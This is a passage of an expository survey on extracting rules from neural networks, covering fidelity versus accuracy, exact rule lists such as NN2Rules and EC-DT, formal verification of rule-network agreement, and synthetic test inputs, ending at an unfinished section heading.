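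Zhou would choose between fidelity and accuracy according to what the rules are for. In "rule extraction using neural networks", the aim is a model that predicts well and that people can read. The network is only a tool for producing it, so Zhou would drop fidelity from the four usual criteria. In "rule extraction for neural networks", the aim is to understand the network, so Zhou would drop accuracy instead. Rules that are more accurate than the network are then undesirable, because they do not show how the network behaves.

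TREPAN's results illustrate why someone might want the rules for their own sake. Craven and Shavlik also trained trees directly on the true labels, using two standard algorithms, C4.5 and ID2-of-3. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the better of the two on all four problems, by 0.5 to 7.2 points, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer branching tests, with an average of 10 for protein coding, compared with 155 for C4.5. A doctor who wanted a readable diagnostic tree would have good reason to prefer TREPAN's, whatever its fidelity.

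The accuracy of extracted rules is worth reporting even when the aim is to understand the network and the extraction method isn't designed to increase accuracy. The rules' accuracy is one of the three numbers needed for the four-cell split, which shows whether the rules reproduce the network's errors. Zhou therefore goes too far in claiming that accuracy is useless for understanding a network, though nobody should choose rules for their accuracy for that purpose.

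Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, restates the dilemma for opaque models in general and agrees with Zhou that there is no sensible compromise between the two aims. Bewley warns that a surrogate which outperforms the original model can hide that model's limitations from the people trying to understand it.

Bewley is mainly interested in agents that choose one action after another, such as a program that drives a simulated car. There is usually no list of correct actions for such agents, so the nearest equivalent of accuracy is how well the agent performs overall. In Bewley and colleagues' driving experiments, the largest decision trees predicted more than 99.9 per cent of the original agents' actions on unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

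The accuracy bound does not apply to agents, because it assumes that both models receive the same inputs, and an agent's actions affect its later inputs. If a surrogate tree turns the wheel slightly differently from the original driving agent, the car ends up in a slightly different position, where the tree may differ from the agent again, and their paths can drift far apart. Bewley therefore distinguishes fidelity in the situations that the original agent encounters from fidelity in those that the surrogate encounters when it is in control.

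### Learning about the world from a surrogate

Some people who extract rules from a network are less interested in the network than in what it predicts, such as disease or house prices. They hope that if the network predicts well and the rules match the network, the rules will reveal something about the disease or the housing market. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this does not follow, however reliable the model and however closely the explanation matches it.

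In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) compared three models on each dataset: a network that predicts quantities, a linear surrogate that imitates the network's outputs, and a linear model fitted directly to the true values. Fidelity here is the R-squared between the surrogate's outputs and the network's. R-squared against the true values measures how well each model predicts.

In a check on artificial data, the true values followed the curve x·sin(x) between −4 and 4, with some random noise. The network predicted them with an R-squared of 0.98. No straight line fits this curve well, so the linear surrogate's fidelity and its R-squared to the true values were both about −0.01.

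The second dataset contained medical insurance costs:

| Comparison | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Surrogate with network (fidelity) | 0.92 |
| Network with true costs | 0.87 |
| Plain linear model with true costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate with true costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced most of the variation in the network's outputs but predicted the true costs worse than a linear model built without the network. Eshbaugh attributes this to the non-linear part of the network's behaviour, which gave the network its advantage over the linear model but which a linear surrogate cannot copy. That part accounted for only 8 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs.

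The plain model unsurprisingly won, because ordinary linear regression finds the linear model with the smallest squared error against the true costs. No other linear model can do better on the same data. The only informative result is how much worse the surrogate did, and that gap is strangely large.

If both linear models are least-squares fits and their scores come from the same data, the shortfall of 0.11 (0.78 − 0.67) equals the part of the network's error that a linear correction would remove. The network's total error on this scale is 0.13 (1 − 0.87), so nearly all of it would be a simple linear trend, which training would normally eliminate. With separate test data the equality would not be exact, but the figure of 0.67 still needs replication before anyone relies on it.

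Eshbaugh's third experiment used California house prices and does not depend on that figure. Eshbaugh trained the models only on the middle 80 per cent of the income range, then tested them on that range and on the lowest and highest 10 per cent. The table gives the results from a poster on the same study, Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* (2026). The errors are root-mean-square errors against the true prices.

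| Income range | Fidelity (R-squared) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

From the middle to the highest income range, fidelity hardly changed, but the network's error rose by almost 80 per cent and the surrogate became the better predictor. Monitoring fidelity alone would not have revealed that the network was failing on the highest incomes. In the lowest range, by contrast, fidelity fell by more than half, while the network's error barely rose.

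Eshbaugh calls the surrogates in this experiment high-fidelity explanations, which is generous because their R-squared of about 0.65 leaves about a third of the variance in the network's outputs unexplained. When two models predict quantities, the counterpart of the accuracy bound is that their root-mean-square errors can differ by no more than the root-mean-square difference between their outputs. A closer surrogate would therefore have had less room to beat the network, and one that matched it almost exactly would have predicted the prices of the highest-income homes almost as badly as the network did.

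## Why is 100 per cent the benchmark, and what does reaching it cost?

If a rule model gives the same output as the network on every input in the domain, anything true of the rule model's outputs is also true of the network's. The rule list for the tomato network never classifies a yellow tomato as ripe, and swapping a medium tomato for a big one of the same colour never changes the class. Both facts also hold for the network, because the two models give the same class to all six kinds of tomato.

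Someone who read the cruder rule "red means ripe" would conclude that size never matters, but the small red tomato is a counterexample. A single input can falsify a claim that contains "every" or "never", so it isn't safe to carry such a claim over from the rules to the network when fidelity is below 100 per cent. Claims about proportions can still be approximately right. At a fidelity of 95 per cent, the share of inputs classed as "ripe" differs between the two models by at most 5 percentage points. But an auditor can't use a rule model with a fidelity of 99.9 per cent to establish whether an applicant's sex ever changes the network's lending decision.

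### Fidelity in logic

In logic, a model of a set of rules is an assignment of true or false to each basic statement that makes all the rules true. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) uses this idea to define what it means for a network to encode rules. The tomato network has six basic statements, such as "a big red tomato is ripe". Each can be true or false, so there are 2⁶ = 64 conceivable patterns of behaviour, and the classes the network assigns determine which one it has. The network is a model of the rules if its pattern makes every rule true.

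d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, define fidelity on this basis. For them, a fidelity measure is any function with values between 0 and 1 that equals 1 if and only if the network is a model of the rules.

This definition barely constrains the values below 1. A measure that gives 0 to any rules that fail anywhere would qualify. So would one that subtracts from 1 the share of basic statements on which the rules and the network differ, which gives "red means ripe" 5/6, the same as its fidelity on the equal crop. Two such measures can give different values to every imperfect rule model, but both always give 1 to the perfect ones and to no others.

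Fidelity of 100 per cent under an input distribution satisfies the definition only if every valid input has some chance of occurring. On a farm that never grows small red tomatoes, "red means ripe" has a fidelity of 100 per cent, although the network is not a model of that rule. Similarly, a perfect score on a sample proves perfect agreement on the domain only if the sample contains the whole domain. Even if 1 per cent of the crop is small and red, a random sample of a hundred tomatoes will include none of that kind about 37 per cent of the time, and the rule will then match the network on the whole sample.

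### Soundness and completeness

Rules are sound if every one of them holds for the network, and complete if everything true of the network's outputs follows from them. The table shows whether each of four sets of tomato rules is sound and complete. The second column gives the number of the 64 patterns that fit the rules.

| Rules | Patterns that fit | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and big means ripe (nothing else) | 32 | yes | no |
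| Red and big means ripe; red and medium means ripe; yellow means not ripe | 2 | yes | no |
| The full rule list, with its default | 1 | yes | yes |
| Red means ripe, anything else not ripe | 1 | no | no |

In d'Avila Garcez and Odense's framework, rules need only be sound to have a fidelity of 1. The single rule in the first row therefore has a fidelity of 1, though it assigns no class to five of the six kinds of tomato. They use a separate term, "semantic encoding", for rules that are also complete.

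The distinction disappears for decision trees and for rule lists with a default. These give every input exactly one class, so only one pattern of classes fits them. If the network's pattern fits, it must be that one. For these models, soundness, completeness and 100 per cent agreement with the network's classes across the domain are equivalent.

### How NN2Rules derives an exact list

Lal and Mithal's method produces rules that are sound and complete by construction. For the tomato network, it starts from the fact that each tomato has exactly one colour and one size. Within each feature, it subtracts the smallest weight from all the weights and adds it to the bias. The result is the same as before, because exactly one value of each feature is always 1. In the first unit, the colour weights 4 and 1 become 3 and 0, the size weights 1, 2 and 2 become 0, 1 and 1, and the bias goes from −5 to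 −3. The two units are now:

h₁ = ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3)

h₂ = ReLU(red + medium + big − 1)

Next, the method works out when each unit is active. It checks the features in a fixed order, here colour and then size, and stops once the remaining features cannot change whether the unit is active. If the tomato is yellow, the sum inside h₁ is at most 1 − 3 = −2, so h₁ is 0 whatever the size. If it is red, the sum is medium + big, which is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The same reasoning applies to h₂. Each unit becomes a short list of conditions, each with a formula, which is what it means for a unit to be piecewise linear.

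The method then merges the lists by pairing each condition for h₁ with each condition for h₂. "Red" and "yellow" contradict each other, so it discards that pair. For the pairs that survive, it adds up the formulas:

| Condition | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | medium + big | medium + big | 2·(medium + big) − 1 |
| yellow | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Finally, the method repeats the earlier search on the last column to find where the total is positive. The total is never positive for yellow tomatoes, and for red ones it is 1 if the tomato is medium or big and −1 if it is small. This gives the familiar rule list. In a network with more layers, the method merges and searches again at each layer.

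Merging six units with 100 conditions each could mean checking a trillion combinations. The fixed order of features avoids most of this work, because two rules are compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, as "red" is of "red, small". Sorting the lists brings compatible rules together, so the time for a merge grows only slightly faster than the total number of rules.

The fixed order also makes the lists longer than necessary. If a network used only size, a list that began with colour would still need separate rules for small red and small yellow tomatoes. Lal and Mithal acknowledge this fragmentation and leave it to future work.

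### The price in rules

Lal and Mithal ran the method on networks with only nine hidden units, six in one layer and three in the next. The counts below cover only the rules for the positive class, such as "earns more than $50,000", since any input that matches none of them gets the default class. The short list keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training example. The last column is calculated from the rule counts and weights every possible input equally.

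| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules, full list | Rules, short list | Short list's fidelity, test data | Short list's fidelity, all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | at most 88.7% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | at most 89.5% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | at most 99.7% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | at most 98.9% |

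The Adult Income network has 277 weights and biases, and describing it exactly takes 12,802 rules. That is about seven times as many as it would take to memorise every distinct positive example in the training data. Dropping 96 per cent of the rules lowers fidelity on test data by less than 1 percentage point.

Dropping the same rules lowers fidelity much more over the whole domain than on the test data. The rules do not overlap, so each dropped rule leaves at least one input that the network puts in the positive class and the short list does not. On Adult Income, dropping 12,249 rules causes at least that many mismatches, or 11.3 per cent of all possible inputs. Many of these inputs may match hardly any real people, in which case the test figure is more useful. But nobody could use the short list to show that the network never behaves in a particular way.

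Test fidelity can also be lower than fidelity over the whole domain. The Cars dataset contains every possible input exactly once, and the short list keeps every rule needed for the training examples, so all its mismatches with the network are in the test set.

The guarantee also has limits. NN2Rules accepts only features with a fixed set of values, so for Adult Income Lal and Mithal divided each numerical feature into three bands and trained the network on the bands. The rules are exact for that network, but a network that took age in years could treat people aged 38 and 39 differently, and rules about age bands could not reproduce that difference if both ages fell in the same band. NN2Rules also accepts sigmoid hidden units, but it treats each one as either on or off, so the rules are strictly exact only for ReLU units.

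d'Avila Garcez and Lamb make a more general point about cost. Soundness, they write, normally comes with exponential complexity, so a measured fidelity may be all that anyone can get in practice. A network's hidden ReLU units show where the exponential comes from. Each is either active or inactive, so ten units have 1,024 possible combinations and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Most combinations can never occur, but an exact method has to find out which ones can.

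### Exact trees and networks built to be read

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* avoids bands with an algorithm called EC-DT, which converts a ReLU network into a decision tree that tests hidden units instead of single features. Each test checks whether one unit's weighted sum is above zero. Once a path has determined which units are active, the rest of the calculation is a plain weighted sum, so the leaf gives the exact output. The algorithm then removes any path whose conditions contradict each other. The tomato network's two units give four paths, but no tomato activates one unit without the other, so only two leaves remain.

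Reaching 100 per cent makes the rules' conditions harder to read. The first test for a tomato would be whether 4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big is more than 5. That is just about readable, but a similar sum of thirty medical measurements would not be.

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* compares EC-DT with two approximate methods. One uses C5, a standard algorithm, to learn a tree with single-feature tests from the network's outputs. The other, Extended C-Net, fits such a tree to the last hidden layer and translates its tests back into weighted sums of the inputs. The table gives averages over 100 networks per problem, each with two hidden layers of five units. In the first problem, which is artificial, the network classifies points as inside or outside a quarter circle.

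| Problem | C5: rules | C5: fidelity | Extended C-Net: rules | Extended C-Net: fidelity | EC-DT: rules | EC-DT: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | 39 | 97.5% | 11 | 98.6% | 13 | 100% |
| Skin | 48 | 91.9% | 8 | 92.6% | 29 | 100% |
| Banknote | 12 | 98.9% | 4 | 99.8% | 46 | 100% |
| Balance | 19 | 84.6% | 9 | 97.5% | 20 | 100% |

On the quarter circle, the exact tree has a third as many rules as the approximate C5 tree. Single-feature tests can only divide the plane parallel to its axes, so they approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase, which would need infinitely many steps to match the boundary exactly. NN2Rules avoids this problem because its domain is finite. On Banknote, by contrast, gaining the last 0.2 percentage points of fidelity increases the number of rules from 4 to 46.

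On these problems, only 13 to 46 of the 1,024 combinations of active units remain after the algorithm removes contradictory paths, which is encouraging. However, it builds the whole tree first, so on a much larger network it would fail before it could remove any.

A different approach is to train a network that someone can read directly. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) does this with a logic in which statements can have any truth value between 0 and 1. In this logic, "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1). A unit computes this if it has two weights of 1, a bias of −1 and an activation function that limits its output to between 0 and 1. With a bias of 0, it computes "x or y", which is min(1, x + y). A network made only of such units is already a formula, so there is no difference between the rules and the network to measure.

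Training is difficult because it has to push every weight to −1, 0 or 1. Leandro tried three training methods on six datasets, with ten runs each. Only one formula was exact without further approximation. It was for MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots, and it puts a robot in the class if the robot has neither a certain body shape nor a certain jacket colour. The formula was right on 97.2 per cent of test cases, but runs of the same method on MONK-3 averaged only 71.4 per cent, which was the highest average for any method on any of the six datasets. Here exactness comes with lower accuracy instead of a longer list. The approach also doesn't help someone who already has a finished network.

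### Approximate methods

If exactness is out of reach, a longer list does not necessarily buy higher fidelity. Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, extract rules that can run on small, low-power chips. They first train a compact network whose activation functions are adjustable curves, either from scratch or to imitate a larger network. They then divide each curve where it turns or bends and combine the resulting intervals into rules. On data from a telescope that has to pick out gamma rays from background particles, they compare their rules with published results for two older weight-based methods, DeepRED and ECLAIRE:

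| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 5,143 | 5.4 | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 3.8 | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Bern2Edge, larger set | 44 | 1.9 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Bern2Edge, smaller set | 24 | 1.9 | 82.8% | 94.6% |

DeepRED needs 13 times as many rules as ECLAIRE to reach the same fidelity, and its accuracy is lower. Bern2Edge appears to beat both with a few dozen rules, although each of its conditions is a weighted sum of up to three features.

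Its fidelity figures are hard to compare with the others, though, because the paper does not make clear whether they measure agreement with the original network or with the compact one from which the rules were extracted. If they measure agreement with the compact network, the rules may match the original less often. For example, if the rules match the compact network on 94.6 per cent of inputs and that network matches the original on 95 per cent, the rules are guaranteed to match the original on only 89.6 per cent.

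The smaller set's higher fidelity is also odd, possibly because the figure counts only inputs that a rule covers. The setting that produces fewer rules also leaves more inputs uncovered, and these go to a separate small decision tree that is not included in the rule counts.

### A short list or an exact one?

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb concede that a large set of rules may be no easier to understand than a large network. But they argue that rules are still better at explaining individual cases, because they leave a trace of how the conclusion follows. The Adult Income list is a good example. Nobody would read 12,802 rules from start to finish. But a person whom the network puts in the high-income class matches exactly one of them, and it has at most nine conditions.

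Two dozen rules with two conditions each fit on a page, and a reader can remember the main ones, so they give an overall picture of the network that the long list cannot. If their fidelity is 95 per cent, the reader also knows that they will disagree with the network on about 5 per cent of inputs like those in the test.

But the reader does not know which inputs those are. Leandro objects to approximate explanations in general because they can be systematically wrong without anyone noticing. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by construction, instead of adding explanations to a black box afterwards.

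The objection is weaker for single decisions than for general claims, provided that someone can still query the network. They can run a case through the network and the short list, and disregard the list's explanation if the classes differ. Even if the classes agree, the network may have reached its answer in a different way. A claim that the network never takes sex into account would need the same check on every possible input, and among extracted rules only the exact list can support it.

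Rule extraction can also provide what Rudin asks for, if the organisation replaces the network with the rules. The rules would then describe the system in use perfectly, whatever their fidelity to the old network. On Adult Income, little accuracy would be lost, since the short list is 85.1 per cent accurate and the network 85.4 per cent. An exact list would also keep the outputs the same, and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb remark that a network becomes arguably superfluous once people know the function it computes.

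An organisation that has to justify decisions its network has already made does not have that option. If it can compute both lists, it would do best to use the short one, with its fidelity stated, to describe how the network usually behaves, and the exact one to justify each decision.

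## Can agreement be proved for every input without any data?

Rules that are exact by construction need no checking. Rules from other methods, such as a tree grown from queries, may also match the network on every input, but showing this requires a proof after extraction. Such a proof is sometimes possible without any real data, because it needs only the network, the rules and a description of the input domain.

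### Trying every input

The simplest proof is to run both models on every input in the domain. In Lal and Mithal's version of Adult Income, five features have 3 possible values each, two have 2, one has 8 and one has 14. Multiplying these numbers gives 108,864 distinct inputs, which a computer can run through a small network in seconds. This gives an exact fidelity figure in which every input counts equally. For the short rule list, anyone who had the network could replace the upper limit of 88.7 per cent with the exact figure and would also get a complete list of the mismatches.

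Enumeration uses only queries, so it works even when the weights are hidden. *BehaVerify* (2026) describes a tool for verifying behaviour trees, a kind of control program, some of which use a neural network. The tool runs the network on every combination of input values and stores the classes in a table, which replaces the network exactly. The combinations must be finite, so the tool requires every input to be a whole number within fixed limits.

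Trying every input becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Thirty yes-or-no features give about 1.07 billion inputs, which would take 18 minutes to check at a million queries a second. Sixty would take more than 36,000 years. If a feature can take any value in a range, the inputs can't all be listed.

### Searching for a counterexample

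The alternative is to search for disagreements with a method that rules out many inputs at once. A rule disagrees with the network if some valid input meets the rule's conditions but the network gives it a different class. In a rule list, those conditions include that no earlier rule applies, and the default needs a check too. If no rule has a counterexample and the rules cover the whole domain, fidelity is 100 per cent.

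A program called a solver can answer such questions if they consist of linear constraints, meaning equations and inequalities between weighted sums. A ReLU unit is not linear, but it is linear on either side of zero. Let z be the unit's weighted sum, h its output, and L and U a negative lower limit and a positive upper limit on z. An extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is off or on:

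h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ U·a

h ≤ z − L·(1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth lines force h to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force h to be 0. The wrong value of a produces a contradiction, so the four lines describe the ReLU exactly. A mixed-integer linear programme is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, together with a quantity to maximise or minimise. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) states network verification in this form.

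For the rule "yellow means not ripe", the constraints require a tomato to have exactly one colour and one size, to be yellow, and to be classed as ripe by the tomato network, which means h₁ + h₂ − 1 ≥ 0. For a yellow tomato, the sum inside the first unit is at most 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, so the unit is off and h₁ is 0. The sum inside the second unit is at most 2 + 3 − 5 = 0, so h₂ is also 0, whether the unit counts as on or off. The total is then −1, which contradicts the requirement that it be at least 0. No counterexample exists, so the solver has proved the rule for all three sizes without trying them one by one.

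For the rule "red means ripe", the solver searches for a red tomato with a negative total. It finds a small one, for which both units output 0 and the total is −1. Anyone can confirm this counterexample with a single query to the network.

Without the constraints on colour and size, the solver could return the impossible small tomato that is both red and yellow as a counterexample to "yellow means not ripe". So a proof requires knowing which inputs are valid, even though it requires no data.

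With more than two classes, each rule needs several solver queries. *Prophecy* (2025), which infers rules from the activity of a network's units, makes one query for each rival class to check whether an input that meets the rule's conditions can score higher for that class than for the rule's own. The rule is proved only if the solver shows that no such input exists for any rival class. If the solver runs out of time without finding a counterexample, the rule remains unproved.

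### Validity-interval analysis

Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, presented a method for checking rules against a network in this way. The method, called validity-interval analysis, also handles sigmoid units.

The method gives every unit an interval that must contain its output. The rule's conditions set the intervals for the inputs. The negation of the rule's conclusion sets the interval for the output unit, and the hidden units start with the full range from 0 to 1. Because a sigmoid always increases, an interval for a unit's output corresponds to an interval for its weighted sum. Everything known about two neighbouring layers can therefore be written as linear constraints.

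Linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value that such constraints allow, then narrows the intervals one at a time. The method works forwards from each layer to the next and back again, repeating this through the network. If the intervals become contradictory, no input can meet the rule's conditions and get the opposite class, so the rule is proved.

If the intervals stop narrowing without a contradiction, the rule may be either true or false. The method can fail to prove a true rule because it treats each pair of layers separately and passes only intervals between them. For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, between 0 and 1, and three hidden units that compute x, y and x + y. The output unit adds the first two and subtracts the third, so the output is always 0. Yet the method could not prove that the output never reaches 0.1. It would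 find that the third unit must be at most 1.9 for the output to reach 0.1, but hidden values of 1, 1 and 0 would still fit their intervals, although no input produces them. A solver that handled all the layers together would find the contradiction.

Thrun tested the method on a network that models a robot arm with five joints. The rules had to separate safe joint positions from those that would drive the arm into the table. The procedure started from a random position, widened the range of each joint angle a little at a time, and checked after each step that the rule still held. One resulting rule, which uses only two of the ten original limits, classifies a position as safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third's is at most 27.3 degrees. It covers 17.1 per cent of all joint positions by volume.

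On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2 per cent of the positions, the first 1,000 covered 61.6 per cent and the first 10,000 covered 84.4 per cent. The later rules fill smaller and smaller gaps near the boundary between safe and unsafe. That boundary is curved, so no finite number of these rules could cover everything. But each rule is proved, so if all positions are equally likely, the full set is certain to match the network on at least 84.4 per cent of them, whatever class the rest are given by default.

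Thrun pointed out that the method can also check rules obtained in other ways, such as those of a decision tree trained on the same data as the network. The method's linear constraints contain the network's weights, so queries alone are not enough, although Lal and Mithal class it as a black-box method.

### How hard is checking in the worst case?

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm proves that deciding whether a set of rules holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. The same is true for Boolean networks, whose units are either on or off and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1.

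A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For rules and a Boolean network, the certificate is an input that breaks a rule. For a ReLU network, Wurm instead uses a list of which units are on and which conditions hold. Once these are fixed, only linear constraints remain, and a computer can quickly tell whether any input satisfies them. Finding the right list is hard because there are exponentially many on-off patterns.

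"Complete" means the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. If a method could check rules quickly in every case, P would equal NP, which few researchers expect.

To show this, Wurm starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a series of clauses, each of which joins three statements with "or", such as "p or q or not r". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes all the clauses true. Any such formula can be turned into a network and a rule as follows:

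1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1. Two groups of ReLU units compute 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x and cut the results off at 0 and 1. The first result stands for "p" and the second for "not p", and at most one of them can be above 0.
2. For each clause, further units add up the values of its three statements and again cut the result off at 0 and 1. A clause can reach 1 only if at least one of its statements is above 0.
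3. The output unit adds up the q clauses, subtracts q − 1 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 only if every clause is 1.

The rule is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". If some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula, entering it as ones and zeros gives an output of 1 and breaks the rule. Any input that breaks the rule also gives a satisfying assignment, in which a variable is true if its "p" value is above 0 and false otherwise. The rule therefore holds exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied, so a fast method for checking rules could also solve 3SAT quickly.

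Wurm writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had previously attempted to verify extracted rules. This seems to conflict with Thrun's paper, in which Thrun did so 30 years earlier. Wurm's contribution is to show how hard verification can be.

He also proves a limit for networks with numerical outputs. Ordinary rules here give a fixed range for the output, such as "between 2 and 3". If a ReLU network's output is not constant, any finite set of ordinary rules that holds for it also holds for some slightly different network. Ordinary rules can therefore be proved to agree with such a network only within a margin, though a rule that gives a formula in terms of the inputs can be exact.

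### What current tools can check

Typical networks may be easier to check than the worst case. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the computation needed in the worst case depends on the number of non-linear units, but several strategies can reduce it in practice. An annual competition tests how well these strategies work. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, each of which had to prove properties or find counterexamples within a time limit. The table shows four of the tasks.

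| Task | Network parameters | Inputs | Region checked | Queries answered by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare an aircraft controller with a piecewise-linear model | 203,000 | 4 | Each region of the linear model | 60 of 60 |
| Decide 3SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | All inputs between 0 and 1 | 100 of 100 |
| Prove a limit on the output of a lattice network | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | A whole square | 32 of 32 |
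| Prove that an image's class is stable (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to given images | 18 of 18 |

The first task is the closest to checking extracted rules. The network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the surrogate is a set of linear formulas, each for its own region of the input space. Each query is whether the network's output stays within a fixed margin of the formula for that region. Nine of the tools answered all 60 queries, proving agreement in 59 and finding a counterexample in one.

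The second task uses much the same construction as Wurm's proof. Four tools solved all 100 formulas. The largest had 100 variables and so about 10³⁰ possible assignments of true and false, far too many to check one by one, although programs designed for 3SAT solve random formulas of this size easily.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what can be proved. The lattice networks have up to 67 million, but most of their weights are zero and they have only two inputs. VGG16 has twice as many parameters, and the best tool still solved every query, but the queries covered only slightly altered versions of particular images. Such proofs need those images as data. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also needs data, because it defines provable agreement between part of a network and the whole over small regions around chosen inputs.

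Other tools compare two networks directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) presents VeryDiff, which tries to prove that a second network gives the same class as the first whenever the first is sufficiently confident. VeryDiff matched or beat a leading general-purpose tool in every case. For three networks, however, both tools could prove agreement only where the first network was at least 99.99999 per cent confident, which is almost no guarantee.

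*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a new version of the standard query language, lets a single query refer to two networks and declare that they have the same structure. The 2026 competition included 50 queries about such pairs, based on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and the winning tool answered all of them. But Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of the property being checked, so the queries may not have been about whether the two networks give equal outputs.

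Two decision trees are much easier to compare. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of the input space, so we can check every pair of leaves, one from each tree, for two that overlap but give different classes. Trees with 1,801 and 4,201 leaves have about 7.6 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this with comparing one tree to a group of trees that vote, which Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 to be NP-hard.

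Trees of those sizes come from *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), which trains trees to imitate networks that control a group of agents, because trees are easier to verify. The paper tests whether tree and network match by measuring fidelity on 20,000 held-out examples, so a proof that the tree never takes a dangerous action does not prove the same for the network. Proving that the two agree on every input would take at least one solver query per leaf, each with 50 input features.

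### Rounding and bugs

Most solvers reason about exact numbers, while a computer running a network rounds at every step. If the two highest class scores are almost equal, rounding can change the class, so a proof about the exact network may not hold for the program people run. To allow for this, the competition organisers count a counterexample in full only if it still works when they run the network themselves. If it misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool receives its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof.

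*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses both proofs and exhaustive testing to compare parts of small language models with short symbolic programs, for example on whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The proofs use exact arithmetic, and the paper also checks the actual model on every input. Each task has only 128 possible inputs, so these runs alone could show that the model part and the program always give the same answer. The solver was needed for other questions, such as whether the answer would stay the same under any small change to the model's internal values.

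Somani also verified a larger model, about the size of GPT-2, on 1,280 prompts. To make this feasible, he had to replace some of the model's components with programs, so the proof applies to the altered model, not the original. The proof also covers only those prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside them.

Verification tools can also have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample, and the overall winner received one. A false counterexample is easy to expose by running both models on it, but a false proof is harder to detect, so Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check. Until then, enumeration is preferable when the domain is small enough, because it tests the program as it actually runs.

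### When the models agree only in part

Proving full agreement does not require an input distribution, because if the rules and the network never differ, fidelity is 100 per cent however often each input occurs. This makes proof especially useful to someone without data, who usually does not know those frequencies.

Once there is a counterexample, fidelity again depends on the distribution of inputs. After finding the small red tomato, the solver can exclude small red tomatoes, search again, and prove that "red means ripe, anything else not ripe" has no other mismatch. But calculating the fidelity requires the share of small red tomatoes, which can only come from information about the crop.

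The same approach gives a guaranteed minimum fidelity when some rules remain unproved. If the solver had proved only the yellow half of the rule, fidelity would be at least the share of yellow tomatoes, or 50 per cent for a crop with equal numbers of each kind.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* suggests requiring exact agreement only on plausible inputs, such as those that resemble real data. A mismatch on one absurd input would then not rule out a proof, but someone would have to define "plausible", and a definition based on resemblance to real data needs that data. For a large network with many features, there may also be too many mismatches to list, in which case researchers usually estimate fidelity from a sample of synthetic inputs.

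## How are synthetic inputs generated to stand in for test data?

Someone who has a network and a rule model but no test data can estimate fidelity in five steps:

1. Describe the valid inputs: the features, the values each can take, and any combinations that cannot occur.
2. Choose an input distribution, that is, how often each valid input should occur.
3. Draw inputs at random from that distribution.
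4. Give every input to both the network and the rule model.
5. Count the inputs on which their classes match and divide by the total.

An ordinary die is enough to generate inputs for the tomato network. Each face stands for one of the six kinds of tomato, and each roll gives one input. After many rolls, the fidelity of "red means ripe" settles near 5/6, its value for the equal crop. Steps 3 to 5 are mechanical, and nearly all the difficulty is in steps 1 and 2.

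As before, the rules should be scored on inputs that the extraction method has not used. Holding back real examples for scoring leaves fewer to learn from, but each synthetic input takes only one query, so there is little reason not to draw a fresh batch. Anyone who uses that batch to choose between several rule models should draw another to score the chosen model, because its lead may be partly due to luck.

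### Impossible inputs

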